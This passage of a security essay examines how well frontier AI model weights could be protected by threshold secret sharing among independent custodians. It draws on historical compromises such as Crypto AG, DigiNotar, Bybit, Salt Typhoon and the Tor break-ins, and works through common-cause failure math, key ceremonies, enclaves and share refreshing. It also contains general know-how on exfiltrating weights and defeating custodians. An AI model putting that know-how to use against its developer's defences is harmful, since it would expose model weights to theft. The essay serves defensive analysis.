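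Some compromises may never come to light. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom and how much. On 29 May 2026 the security engineer Taylor Hornby, working with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found a flaw, present since May 2022, that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, explain that cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone used the flaw before developers fixed it, because Zcash's privacy would hide counterfeit coins too. They think it unlikely that anyone did, since expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and Hornby had searched for it deliberately with the newest tools.

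The Zcash flaw was a mistake in the code, not a secretly controlled party, but the victims of a copied secret can be just as uncertain. Juniper's customers still do not know whether anyone read their traffic. Zcash's developers have a possible remedy in moving the coins into a new pool and counting them as they move. Counting cannot show whether someone has copied a share of an AI model, because the original is still there.

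### No count of honest parties

To estimate how often parties come under covert control, researchers would also need to know how many did not. If five of the 50 certificate authorities operating throughout a ten-year period were under covert control at some point, the rate was 1 percent per authority per year. If there were 500 authorities, it was 0.1 percent. Even a complete register would not settle the rate, because an authority may have been under covert control without anyone discovering it.

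Two of the sources did count both kinds, Mixon-Baca and colleagues for VPN providers and Crypto Museum for cipher-machine makers. But both counts have the weaknesses already described, and neither can be used as the rate among custodians, because custodians would be different organisations doing different work.

### Cases with one party and cases with several

Many of the cases concern one party only, and these say little about the chance that several fail together. The table sorts the cases into three classes:

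- **Single:** the actor compromised one party, and that was enough.
- **Joint:** one actor compromised several parties that had separate owners or managers.
- **Nominally separate:** users counted several parties or approvals, but one owner, operator, login or tool could satisfy them all.

| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Single | Control of the maker was enough to expose a customer's messages |
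| Omnisec and other Western cipher makers (alleged) | Joint | The same group of agencies influenced competing makers |
| Dual EC standard (alleged) | Single | The NSA chose the points |
| Juniper | Single | One altered constant in one vendor's code |
| WoSign and StartCom | Nominally separate | One owner and one issuing system |
| TrustCor (alleged) | Single | Suspected outside control of one authority |
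| VPN families | Nominally separate | Each family shared servers or code |
| Comodo and DigiNotar | Single, twice | Probably the same intruder, but months apart |
| Vodafone Greece | Single | Intruders in one carrier's exchanges |
| Salt Typhoon | Joint | One campaign in at least nine competing American carriers |
| FBI surveillance system | Single | One agency's system, entered through a vendor |
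| Multichain | Nominally separate | One cloud account ran every node |
| Bitfinex | Nominally separate | BitGo apparently approved whatever Bitfinex's logins requested |
| Bybit | Nominally separate | All the signers relied on one web page |
| Binance and Bitget | Single | At Binance, the company's own signing service approved the payments |
| Chainflip | Unclear | Nobody has published how the key leaked |
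| Cambridge Five | Joint | One service had informants in several British institutions |
| Silvermaster and Perlo groups | Joint | One service had informants in several American agencies |
| Los Alamos | Single | Several informants in one laboratory |

Some of these labels are debatable. Bitfinex, for example, becomes a single case if the thief took both of the exchange's own keys.

In the joint cases, the attacker did not have to reach any threshold. Compromising one carrier or ministry yielded valuable secrets, and each further one yielded more. Multichain, Bitfinex, Bybit and Chainflip did use a threshold to protect the money. At the first three, the attacker apparently met it without having to compromise independent holders one by one. The Chainflip case remains unexplained.

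The list therefore contains no established case of an actor collecting enough shares to reconstruct a secret from holders who were really independent. This may be hard to do, but attackers have also had few opportunities, because few organisations have ever split a valuable secret among independent companies. A thief who copied the shares and kept quiet would also be missing from the list.

### The common-cause model

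Engineers who design safety systems have a similar problem. A nuclear plant may install three pumps where one would do, and the designers need to know how likely all three are to fail together. A flood or a bad batch of parts can disable all three, so the designers can't just multiply the pumps' individual failure probabilities as they could if the pumps failed independently.

The beta factor model is the simplest way to allow for this. Let *p* be the probability that an actor compromises any given custodian over some period, say ten years. A fraction *b* (engineers write β) of that risk comes from causes that affect all the custodians at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. The rest comes from causes that affect each custodian separately.

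If the actor needs all *n* shares, there are two ways to get them. A common cause delivers every share at once, with probability *bp*. Otherwise the actor has to compromise the custodians one at a time. Each separate compromise has probability (1 − *b*)*p*, so the chance of succeeding at all *n* is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. Together,

P ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it counts twice the small chance that both happen.

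With *p* = 0.05, *b* = 0.1 and three custodians, the common cause contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the separate route contributes 0.045³, or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0051, or one in 196. If the custodians were fully independent, the probability would be 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. A modest shared risk therefore makes the loss of the secret about 40 times more likely.

With ten custodians, the separate route contributes only about 3 in 100 trillion to the total risk, but the common cause still contributes 0.005. Adding seven custodians therefore reduces the total risk by less than 2 percent. Keeping three custodians and cutting *b* from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces it by a factor of about eight.

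With a threshold of two out of three, the actor can succeed by separately compromising at least two custodians. For a separate risk *q* = 0.045, the probability of this is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, or about 0.006. Adding 0.005 for the common cause gives about 0.011, compared with 0.007 under independence. The difference is smaller than before because two separate break-ins were already fairly likely.

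| Fraction *b* | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.000125 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p* for weight custodians, and the historical cases do not determine *b*. The number of joint cases divided by the total would mostly reflect which stories became famous and which ones suited the subject.

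### What it takes to measure a shared risk

The nuclear industry can estimate such fractions because it records ordinary failures as well as spectacular ones. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search operators' failure reports and enter the common-cause events in a database. Analysts then estimate what share of all failure events disabled exactly two components of a group, exactly three, and so on. To do this, they also need a count of the failures that affected only one component, and nobody keeps such a count for custodians, certificate authorities or cipher makers.

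Even with this database, the estimates are difficult. In one example, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1.1 percent of events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start involve exactly two pumps, but that the share is about 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental. The initial estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times as high as the general ones, while those for pumps are 40 to 70 percent lower. If parts of the same plant differ this much, a figure from cryptocurrency exchanges or telephone carriers would be a poor guide to weight custodians.

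Success in preventing failures also makes the risk harder to measure. American nuclear plants had 164 common-cause events in the five years from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Ma and colleagues warn that the risk will become harder to estimate as the data run out. They also report a concern that figures from within one reactor unit overstate the link between equipment in different units, which is probably weaker in most cases. Likewise, a failure rate measured across several servers at one company would not apply to several companies.

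Also, nobody is trying to make pumps fail. An attacker who needs three shares will look for something the three custodians have in common, as the Bybit thieves did when they broke into Safe instead of infecting the signers one by one. The right value of *b* therefore depends on the attacker, and a figure from ordinary break-ins would probably be too low for a patient state service.

### Two break-ins and a bad batch of keys at Tor

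Some cases show separation working. Tor, the anonymity network, hides who is communicating with whom by sending traffic through a chain of relays. A user's software chooses relays from a trusted list, which a small group of servers called directory authorities produce by voting. An attacker who controlled a majority of these servers could publish a false list and steer users onto the attacker's own relays.

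In January 2010 the Tor Project (2010) announced that intruders had broken into two of the seven authorities. A valid list needed four, so the intruders were two short. The authorities' long-term keys were probably safe because they were not on the affected machines. But the authorities had used them to approve temporary signing keys that were valid until April and May, so the project replaced all the keys.

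The threshold worked as its designers intended, but the attack did not really test it. The Tor Project concluded that the intruders wanted fast servers from which to attack other targets, and had not realised what they had broken into. The case shows that two authorities can be compromised without the other five, but leaves open whether the five would have withstood someone who wanted a majority.

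One of the two machines also hosted Tor's source code. An intruder who changed that code might have reached the other authorities, and every user, through an ordinary update, without breaking into two more servers. The project checked the code and found no changes. Git, its version-control system, identifies each version by a hash that depends on the whole history, so developers who already had a copy of the code would have noticed tampering the next time they updated their copy.

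Tor had come closer to losing a majority of its authorities in 2008, without any break-in. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had introduced a bug into its copy of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, that made new keys easy to guess. The Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* (2008) warned that at least three of the six authorities then used by the newest version of Tor had such weak keys, which was "uncomfortably close" to the four needed for a majority.

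The other three authorities had not created their keys with the faulty software, according to Tor Project's *Tor 0.2.0.26-rc is out* (2008). Variety in software therefore kept an attacker one key short, whether or not anyone had planned it. The beta factor model leaves out this kind of event because it assumes a common cause affects either everyone or no one. Two of the three authorities with weak keys, moria1 and gabelmoo, were also the two that intruders broke into in 2010. That could be a coincidence, but the model also assumes that all custodians are equally easy to compromise, and real ones will not be.

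### Key ceremonies

At a key ceremony, several people create or use an important key together under a fixed procedure. The longest-running public example protects the root key of the domain name system, the directory in which computers look up websites' addresses. The key's signatures let computers check that the top level of the directory is genuine. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* forbids activating the hardware that holds the key without three of seven officers. The officers must come from "organizationally separate parties" that are not affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the organisations that run the root.

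Few of the other systems had such a rule about independence. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the officers usually meet four times a year and the 62nd ceremony was on 12 August 2026. Nobody has publicly reported a compromise of the key. That is encouraging, but an outsider cannot tell how many serious attempts there were. The officers also depend on equipment that a single organisation runs, so their independence does not protect them from a fault in it.

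In other ceremonies, participants create a secret and then destroy it. Zcash needed a set of public numbers for checking its hidden payments, and anyone who learned the secret behind those numbers could counterfeit coins. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that each participant generated one piece of the secret, used it to compute part of the public numbers, and then deleted it. Nobody could rebuild the secret if even one participant really deleted their piece, so an attacker had to compromise all of them.

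The participants destroyed the computers they used, and the security firm NCC Group took part under a pseudonym without the organisers' knowledge. Electric Coin Company's *Ceremony Audit Results* says that NCC Group's findings supported confidence in the ceremony, but none of these precautions guaranteed against a compromise.

The ceremony may have worked perfectly and still failed to protect Zcash. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) reports that in March 2018 the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found unnecessary extra numbers that the algorithm had produced. Anyone could have used these numbers, which were in the ceremony's public record, to counterfeit coins without a single participant's piece. An upgrade that October removed the flaw, and the public learned of it only afterwards, from the announcement *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully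 Remediated*.

The largest ceremony of this kind took place in 2023 for Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency the Bybit thieves stole. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days. It found that many came from linked addresses controlled by single entities, so there were fewer independent participants than contributions. This did no harm, because the ceremony again needed only one honest participant, however many others were false. With a threshold such as Chainflip's 100 out of 150, each false participant would have brought an attacker closer to the secret.

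The organisers also tried to reduce common causes of failure. They accepted 14 special contributions so that a fault in the ordinary website could not spoil every contribution. Most of these used unusual sources of randomness, such as a chemical explosion or a satellite, and two used separately written software. Participants could also choose among seven command-line programs written by different teams, but four of these relied on the same cryptographic library, blst, so they were not fully independent.

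Comparing weight custodians with these ceremonies favours the custodians, because a ceremony participant had to be honest and secure only until they deleted their piece, which might take an evening. A custodian has to keep its share for as long as the developer wants to use the model, and an intruder can try again every day. The officers of the domain name system are a closer match because they have to protect a key that stays in use for years.

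### Why successes seldom become public

A threshold scheme succeeds when an attacker who has some of the shares cannot get the rest. Such a success usually leaves no missing money, court case or parliamentary inquiry. The attacker has no reason to announce the attempt, and the custodian who lost a share may never notice or may prefer not to tell its customers. The public knows about the smartcard in DigiNotar's vault, which may have saved one authority's key, only because the rest of the company's security failed so badly that the government had it investigated.

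The break-in at Tor became known because the project chose to disclose it, even though it had found no harm to users. The project ended its announcement by warning that readers "shouldn't assume those who don't disclose security breaches never have any". A company selling secure storage would have had a strong commercial reason to repair the two servers and say nothing.

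## What the cases predict for custodians of model weights

No frontier developer has announced that it splits its weights among custodians by secret sharing. Developers rent much of their computing, so they give complete copies of their weights to outside companies. Like the customers in the historical cases, they already depend on outsiders, but they do so without the protection of a secret-sharing threshold.

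### Who holds frontier weights in late 2026

A company that hosts a model has to load the weights onto its machines to run it, so it is a custodian of those weights. By November 2025, for example, customers could use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, inferred from the many regions where the models were offered that copies of the weights were in a large number of data centres belonging to all three. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic also uses computers belonging to SpaceX and other, unnamed companies, though a computing contract does not reveal which models run there.

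When every host has a complete copy of the weights, a thief needs to steal from only one. If each of five hosts independently had a 5 percent chance of losing its copy over ten years, the chance that at least one copy got out would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If each host instead held a share, and three shares were needed to reconstruct the weights, the chance of losing enough shares would be about 0.1 percent. Anything that could compromise several hosts at once would raise that figure.

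A stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the product customers use. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that the public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5. The public version has broader filters that block risky requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights without the filters would therefore have the Mythos 5 model.

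### The RAND scale and its successors

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, defines the five security levels usually used to judge how well weights are protected. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand states. By the time of the report, RAND already counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that had been among the most capable of its time.

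A later RAND study extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which is harder to protect because so many people share it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level, which should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for that level.

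The leading developers seem to be well short of it. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but in its own August report the company places sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new methods, outside the scope of its current safeguards and says that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

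Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. The highest is roughly level 4, for AI that has largely replaced human AI researchers. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review of such policies, criticizes the levels for being only recommendations and lacking details.

### Whether a developer can trust its hosts

Habryka's post started an argument over Anthropic's policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the machines that run Claude, so a team at any of them with a senior executive's approval would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. Habryka guessed there was a 6 percent chance that one of the three would decide within a year that trying to steal the weights was worth the risk.

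Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere. Another employee said the policy did not cover this threat, and doubted executives would approve such a theft. The policy made an exception for "sophisticated insiders", and the two sides disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff counted as insiders. Habryka thought including them would raise the number of people covered by the exception from 50 or 100 to between 2,000 and 3,000. The employee thought Anthropic's own staff would still outnumber the outsiders.

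A commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its employees can reach customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found "no gaps" that would undermine this claim. Crypto AG's customers never had such a strong assurance. Habryka replied that a moderately skilled team with physical access to the hardware could still extract the weights. A developer can't easily settle this alone. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges that outsiders can find it difficult to verify how a host restricts its own staff.

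### Running a model without handing it over

The same paper explains that hosts get the whole model because running it means multiplying the user's input by the weights, so the computer needs direct access to every weight. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers were still too slow for models of this size, and multi-party computation also adds heavy overhead.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend hardware enclaves, protected areas of a chip whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The developer sends the weights encrypted. The chip signs a statement identifying the exact program it is running, and the enclave gets the decryption key only if that program is approved.

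An enclave greatly reduces the number of people at the host who could copy the weights. But the developer has to trust the chip's maker and the cloud company, which must guarantee that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key. If several hosts use the same type of chip, one flaw in it could expose the model at all of them, much as one altered web page deceived all of Bybit's signers.

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes dividing a model's computation between two machines. It splits the weights into two parts that add up to the original. A trusted machine keeps a small part containing most of the useful information, and a cheap, untrusted machine gets the rest and does most of the computation.

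Suppose one layer of the model has a single weight, 7. The trusted machine keeps 5 and gives 2 to the untrusted machine. The layer should multiply its input, 3, by 7 to get 21. To hide the input, the trusted machine adds a random number, 6, and sends 9. The untrusted machine returns 2 × 9 = 18. The trusted machine subtracts the random number's contribution, 2 × 6 = 12, to get 6, then adds its own 5 × 3 = 15 to get 21. Without the random number, whoever controls the untrusted machine could see 3 go into this layer and 21 go into the next, and divide 21 by 3 to find the weight.

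*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that an untrusted machine that follows the protocol learns no more from these exchanges than it would from using the model normally. The proof assumes that the part handed over is of no real use to a thief. The method suits a model that runs partly on a customer's laptop. It is not a threshold scheme, because one machine holds nearly everything of value and Refael and colleagues assume that no attacker gets into it.

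### Five predictions

The historical cases support five predictions about what would happen if developers began giving shares of their weights to several companies. Any of these predictions could be wrong.

1. Among the first ten such schemes, at least one will have two custodians with a common owner, operator or essential supplier that the developer did not know about. WoSign secretly owned StartCom, three supposedly competing VPN providers used one password, and one cloud account apparently ran all of Multichain's nodes. Among large listed companies, a shared supplier is much more likely than a hidden owner. A thorough search of all ten schemes that found nothing would count against this prediction.

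2. A custodian that approves every correctly formatted request will add almost no protection against an intruder in the developer's network. BitGo apparently approved more than 2,000 fraudulent withdrawals, and Binance's signing service signed 50 nearly identical requests to hand over one wallet. A developer could test its custodians cheaply. Its own security team could use real staff credentials to ask for the whole model at a new address, and count how many custodians refuse.

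3. If an intruder gets into one custodian, the same intruder will be in others more often than chance would suggest. Salt Typhoon entered at least nine American carriers, and one attacker probably obtained false certificates through both Comodo and DigiNotar. To test this, every custodian would have to search its systems whenever one of them confirmed an intrusion, and compare the results with those of routine searches.

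4. Scheduled audits will miss most covert compromises. WoSign's auditor and the laboratory that certified Juniper's software both missed serious faults. The record is biased here, since an audit that frightens off an attacker leaves no case to study. A developer could hide a harmless extra administrator's account at a custodian before an audit and see whether the auditor finds it.

5. If a state secretly controls a custodian, it will usually take months or years for anyone else to find out, and occasionally decades. It took seven months at Vodafone Greece, about 40 months at Juniper, and at least seven years at Crypto AG before even a deceived employee spoke up. This prediction fails if custodians repeatedly catch state intruders within days.

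The prediction about automatic approval is the most certain, because it follows almost directly from how such a custodian works. The prediction about shared intruders is the least certain. It relies heavily on the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone carriers, which are connected to each other in ways that custodians need not be.

A recent incident at Anthropic resembles the milder cases. A few contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models they were not supposed to, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. DigiNotar also learned about its problem with the Google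 certificate from an outsider.

### How weights differ from keys and certificates

Most of the historical secrets were small. A private key fits on a slip of paper, but frontier weights take up terabytes, as RAND pointed out, which makes a theft easier to notice or block. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, and a sudden transfer of that size should set off an alarm.

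A patient thief can copy the weights more slowly, taking about 19 days at 10 megabits a second or about six months at 1 megabit a second. DigiNotar's intruder had 32 days before the company noticed anything, and Vodafone's had seven months. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if someone strictly limits how much data can leave over the network. Such a limit is feasible because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights, but it does not stop a host's own staff from copying the weights onto a disk and carrying it out.

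Splitting the weights themselves gives a thief more data to steal, because each share in Shamir's scheme is as large as the secret. Three shares of this model total 6 terabytes, held in three places. Encrypting the weights and splitting only the key takes less storage, but the thief then needs only one large file and three small shares. Each share might be 32 bytes long, the same size as the constant that someone changed at Juniper.

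In other respects, weights are harder to protect. Browser makers made DigiNotar's certificates useless within days of learning about the break-in, but nobody can revoke a copied model. The developer can only release a better one and wait for the stolen copy to become outdated, which may not take long. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, is already as capable as Mythos 5. A foreign ministry may need to keep its messages secret for 30 years, while two years of secrecy might preserve most of a model's commercial value. Some of the intruders in the historical cases needed less than two years.

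As RAND noted, commercial models also have to be available all the time, so a custodian could not keep its share in a vault, like DigiNotar's smartcard. Split custody is much better suited to models that are not running, such as backups, retired models and finished models awaiting release. A developer could start with those without slowing any product.

Secretly copying model weights, unlike stealing cryptocurrency, causes no visible loss. The developer might suspect theft if a rival released a very similar model, but the similarity could now also be explained by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a September 2026 warning in which American agencies said that six Chinese companies had used distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini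 and Grok. Distillation requires no access to the weights, so split custody would not prevent it, and someone who had stolen the weights could pass the theft off as distillation.

### Refreshing the shares

Custodians can renew, or refresh, their shares without rebuilding the secret.

In the first section's example, the line 7 + 3x hid the secret 7, and the three holders had the shares 10, 2 and 5 (keeping only remainders after division by 11). To refresh the shares, the holders add a second random line that equals 0 at x = 0, say 5x. Its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 10 and 4, and adding these to the old shares gives 4, 1 and 9. The new shares lie on the line 7 + 8x, which still hides 7.

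Suppose an intruder copied the first holder's share, 10, before the refresh and the second holder's share, 1, after it. Working modulo 11, the intruder would calculate a slope of 1 − 10 = −9 ≡ 2 and a secret of 10 − 2 = 8, which is wrong. Two shares from the same period give the right secret. After the refresh, the shares are 4 and 1, so the slope is 1 − 4 = −3 ≡ 8 and the secret is 4 − 8 = −4 ≡ 7.

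In practice, each custodian contributes a random line and the group adds them all, so nobody knows the whole change. The custodians must also delete the old shares, including any in backups. Otherwise, a later intruder could collect a matching set from an earlier period.

If Comodo and DigiNotar had held shares of one secret, refreshing the shares monthly would have made the share stolen in the first attack useless before the second attack three months later.

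Refreshing the shares does not stop an intruder who is inside enough custodians at once. Suppose the threshold is three, and an intruder enters a new custodian every two months and stays in each unnoticed for seven, as the intruders at Vodafone did. After four months the intruder is inside three custodians and can copy three matching shares in one day, and even hourly refreshing would not prevent this.

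Suppose each custodian expels the intruder after 11 days, the median in Mandiant's figures for ordinary break-ins. The intruder then never has access to more than one custodian at a time, and monthly refreshing makes each stolen share useless before the next theft. Yearly refreshing would be too slow, because three thefts could fall in the same year. The best refresh period therefore depends on how quickly custodians find intruders. If they take years, as with Salt Typhoon, no period is short enough.

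An altered random number generator would also defeat refreshing. Someone who could predict the line 5x would add 5 to the stolen share, 10, and get the new share, 4 (modulo 11).

Refreshing the shares also conflicts with watching for large transfers. If five custodians hold full-size shares of a 2-terabyte model, each has to send about 8 terabytes to the others at every refresh. That is practical, since it takes less than two hours at 10 gigabits a second, but it makes large outgoing transfers look normal. Splitting only the key avoids this problem but makes the shares much easier to steal.

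### Four checks tested on past cases

Before and while relying on a group of custodians, a developer could check who owns each company, who can log in as its administrator, whether it can refuse a request, and whether it keeps logs where an intruder cannot change them.

| Check | Would probably have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | WoSign and StartCom | Vodafone Greece, Juniper, Salt Typhoon |
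| Operator accounts | Multichain, DigiNotar, VPN Family A | Bybit, Crypto AG |
| Power to refuse | Bitfinex and BitGo, Binance | Juniper, Crypto AG |
| Outside logs | DigiNotar, Vodafone Greece | Cambridge Five, Juniper |

A search of company registers would have revealed that WoSign had bought StartCom. Swiss police traced Crypto AG's owners only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation, so a developer looking for evidence of a hidden owner would have found nothing conclusive. A developer that rejected any custodian unable to prove who owned it would have turned Crypto AG away without knowing about the CIA. This stricter rule would also exclude some honest companies with private investors, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the developer needs only a handful of custodians.

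**Operator accounts.** An inspector checking the administrator accounts at Multichain would have found them all in one man's name, if the team's description is right. At DigiNotar, the same login worked on all eight certificate servers. Bybit's signers would have passed the inspection because each had a separate key and device, but they relied on software from Safe, and the compromise came through that supplier. An inspection of weight custodians therefore also has to cover the software they rely on.

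**Power to refuse.** A test request would have exposed the automatic approvals at Binance and, probably, at BitGo. It would also have shown that DigiNotar's servers signed requests no employee had approved. A custodian of model weights should at least require separate confirmation before it releases its share to a new address. This would be a small burden, because developers move whole models far less often than an exchange pays its customers.

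Logs kept outside an organisation can expose wrongdoing inside it, as the public certificate logs exposed WoSign's backdating. If DigiNotar had been required to use such logs in 2011, the rogue Google certificate would have been public from the day the intruder made it. Vodafone's own call records might have revealed the shadow phones if someone had analysed them on a separate computer. Logs are much less effective against a spy who is entitled to see the material, as Philby was.

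None of the four would have found Juniper's altered constant. Custodians could reduce that danger by using separately written software, since such variety helped Tor's authorities in 2008.

### How much a developer can rely on separation

One can make a strong case that the non-collusion assumption is too weak for this purpose. States are the actors most likely to want frontier weights, and they have compromised several institutions at once before, including British institutions through the Cambridge Five, the cipher makers of Western Europe and the American telephone carriers. A state can spend years on the task and needs to succeed only once, because nobody can take back a copied model. The developer might not find out until the model is obsolete. If the custodians are all in one country, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be, their government could order all of them to hand over their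 shares and keep the order secret. Better technical protection also makes it more attractive to recruit an employee or buy a supplier instead.

The opposing argument is that the arrangements that failed, including StartCom, Multichain, BitGo and the VPN families, were separate only in name, and in most of these cases a few days of checking would have revealed it. There is no established case of an attacker collecting a threshold of shares from custodians whose independence somebody had verified. Even imperfect separation would improve on present practice, in which several hosts each have a complete copy and any one of them could lose it. It would stop a single dishonest employee, a gang that breaks into one host, or one cloud company that decides to cheat.

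Verified separation between custodians has no known failures, but this is weak evidence because hardly anyone has tried it. The case for it over present practice is still persuasive, even if we can learn little from past cases about rates of compromise. It is worth having for models that are not in use, where it causes little delay. It would not justify a claim that the weights are safe from a determined state, and a developer that relaxed its other defences because it had five custodians could end up worse off.
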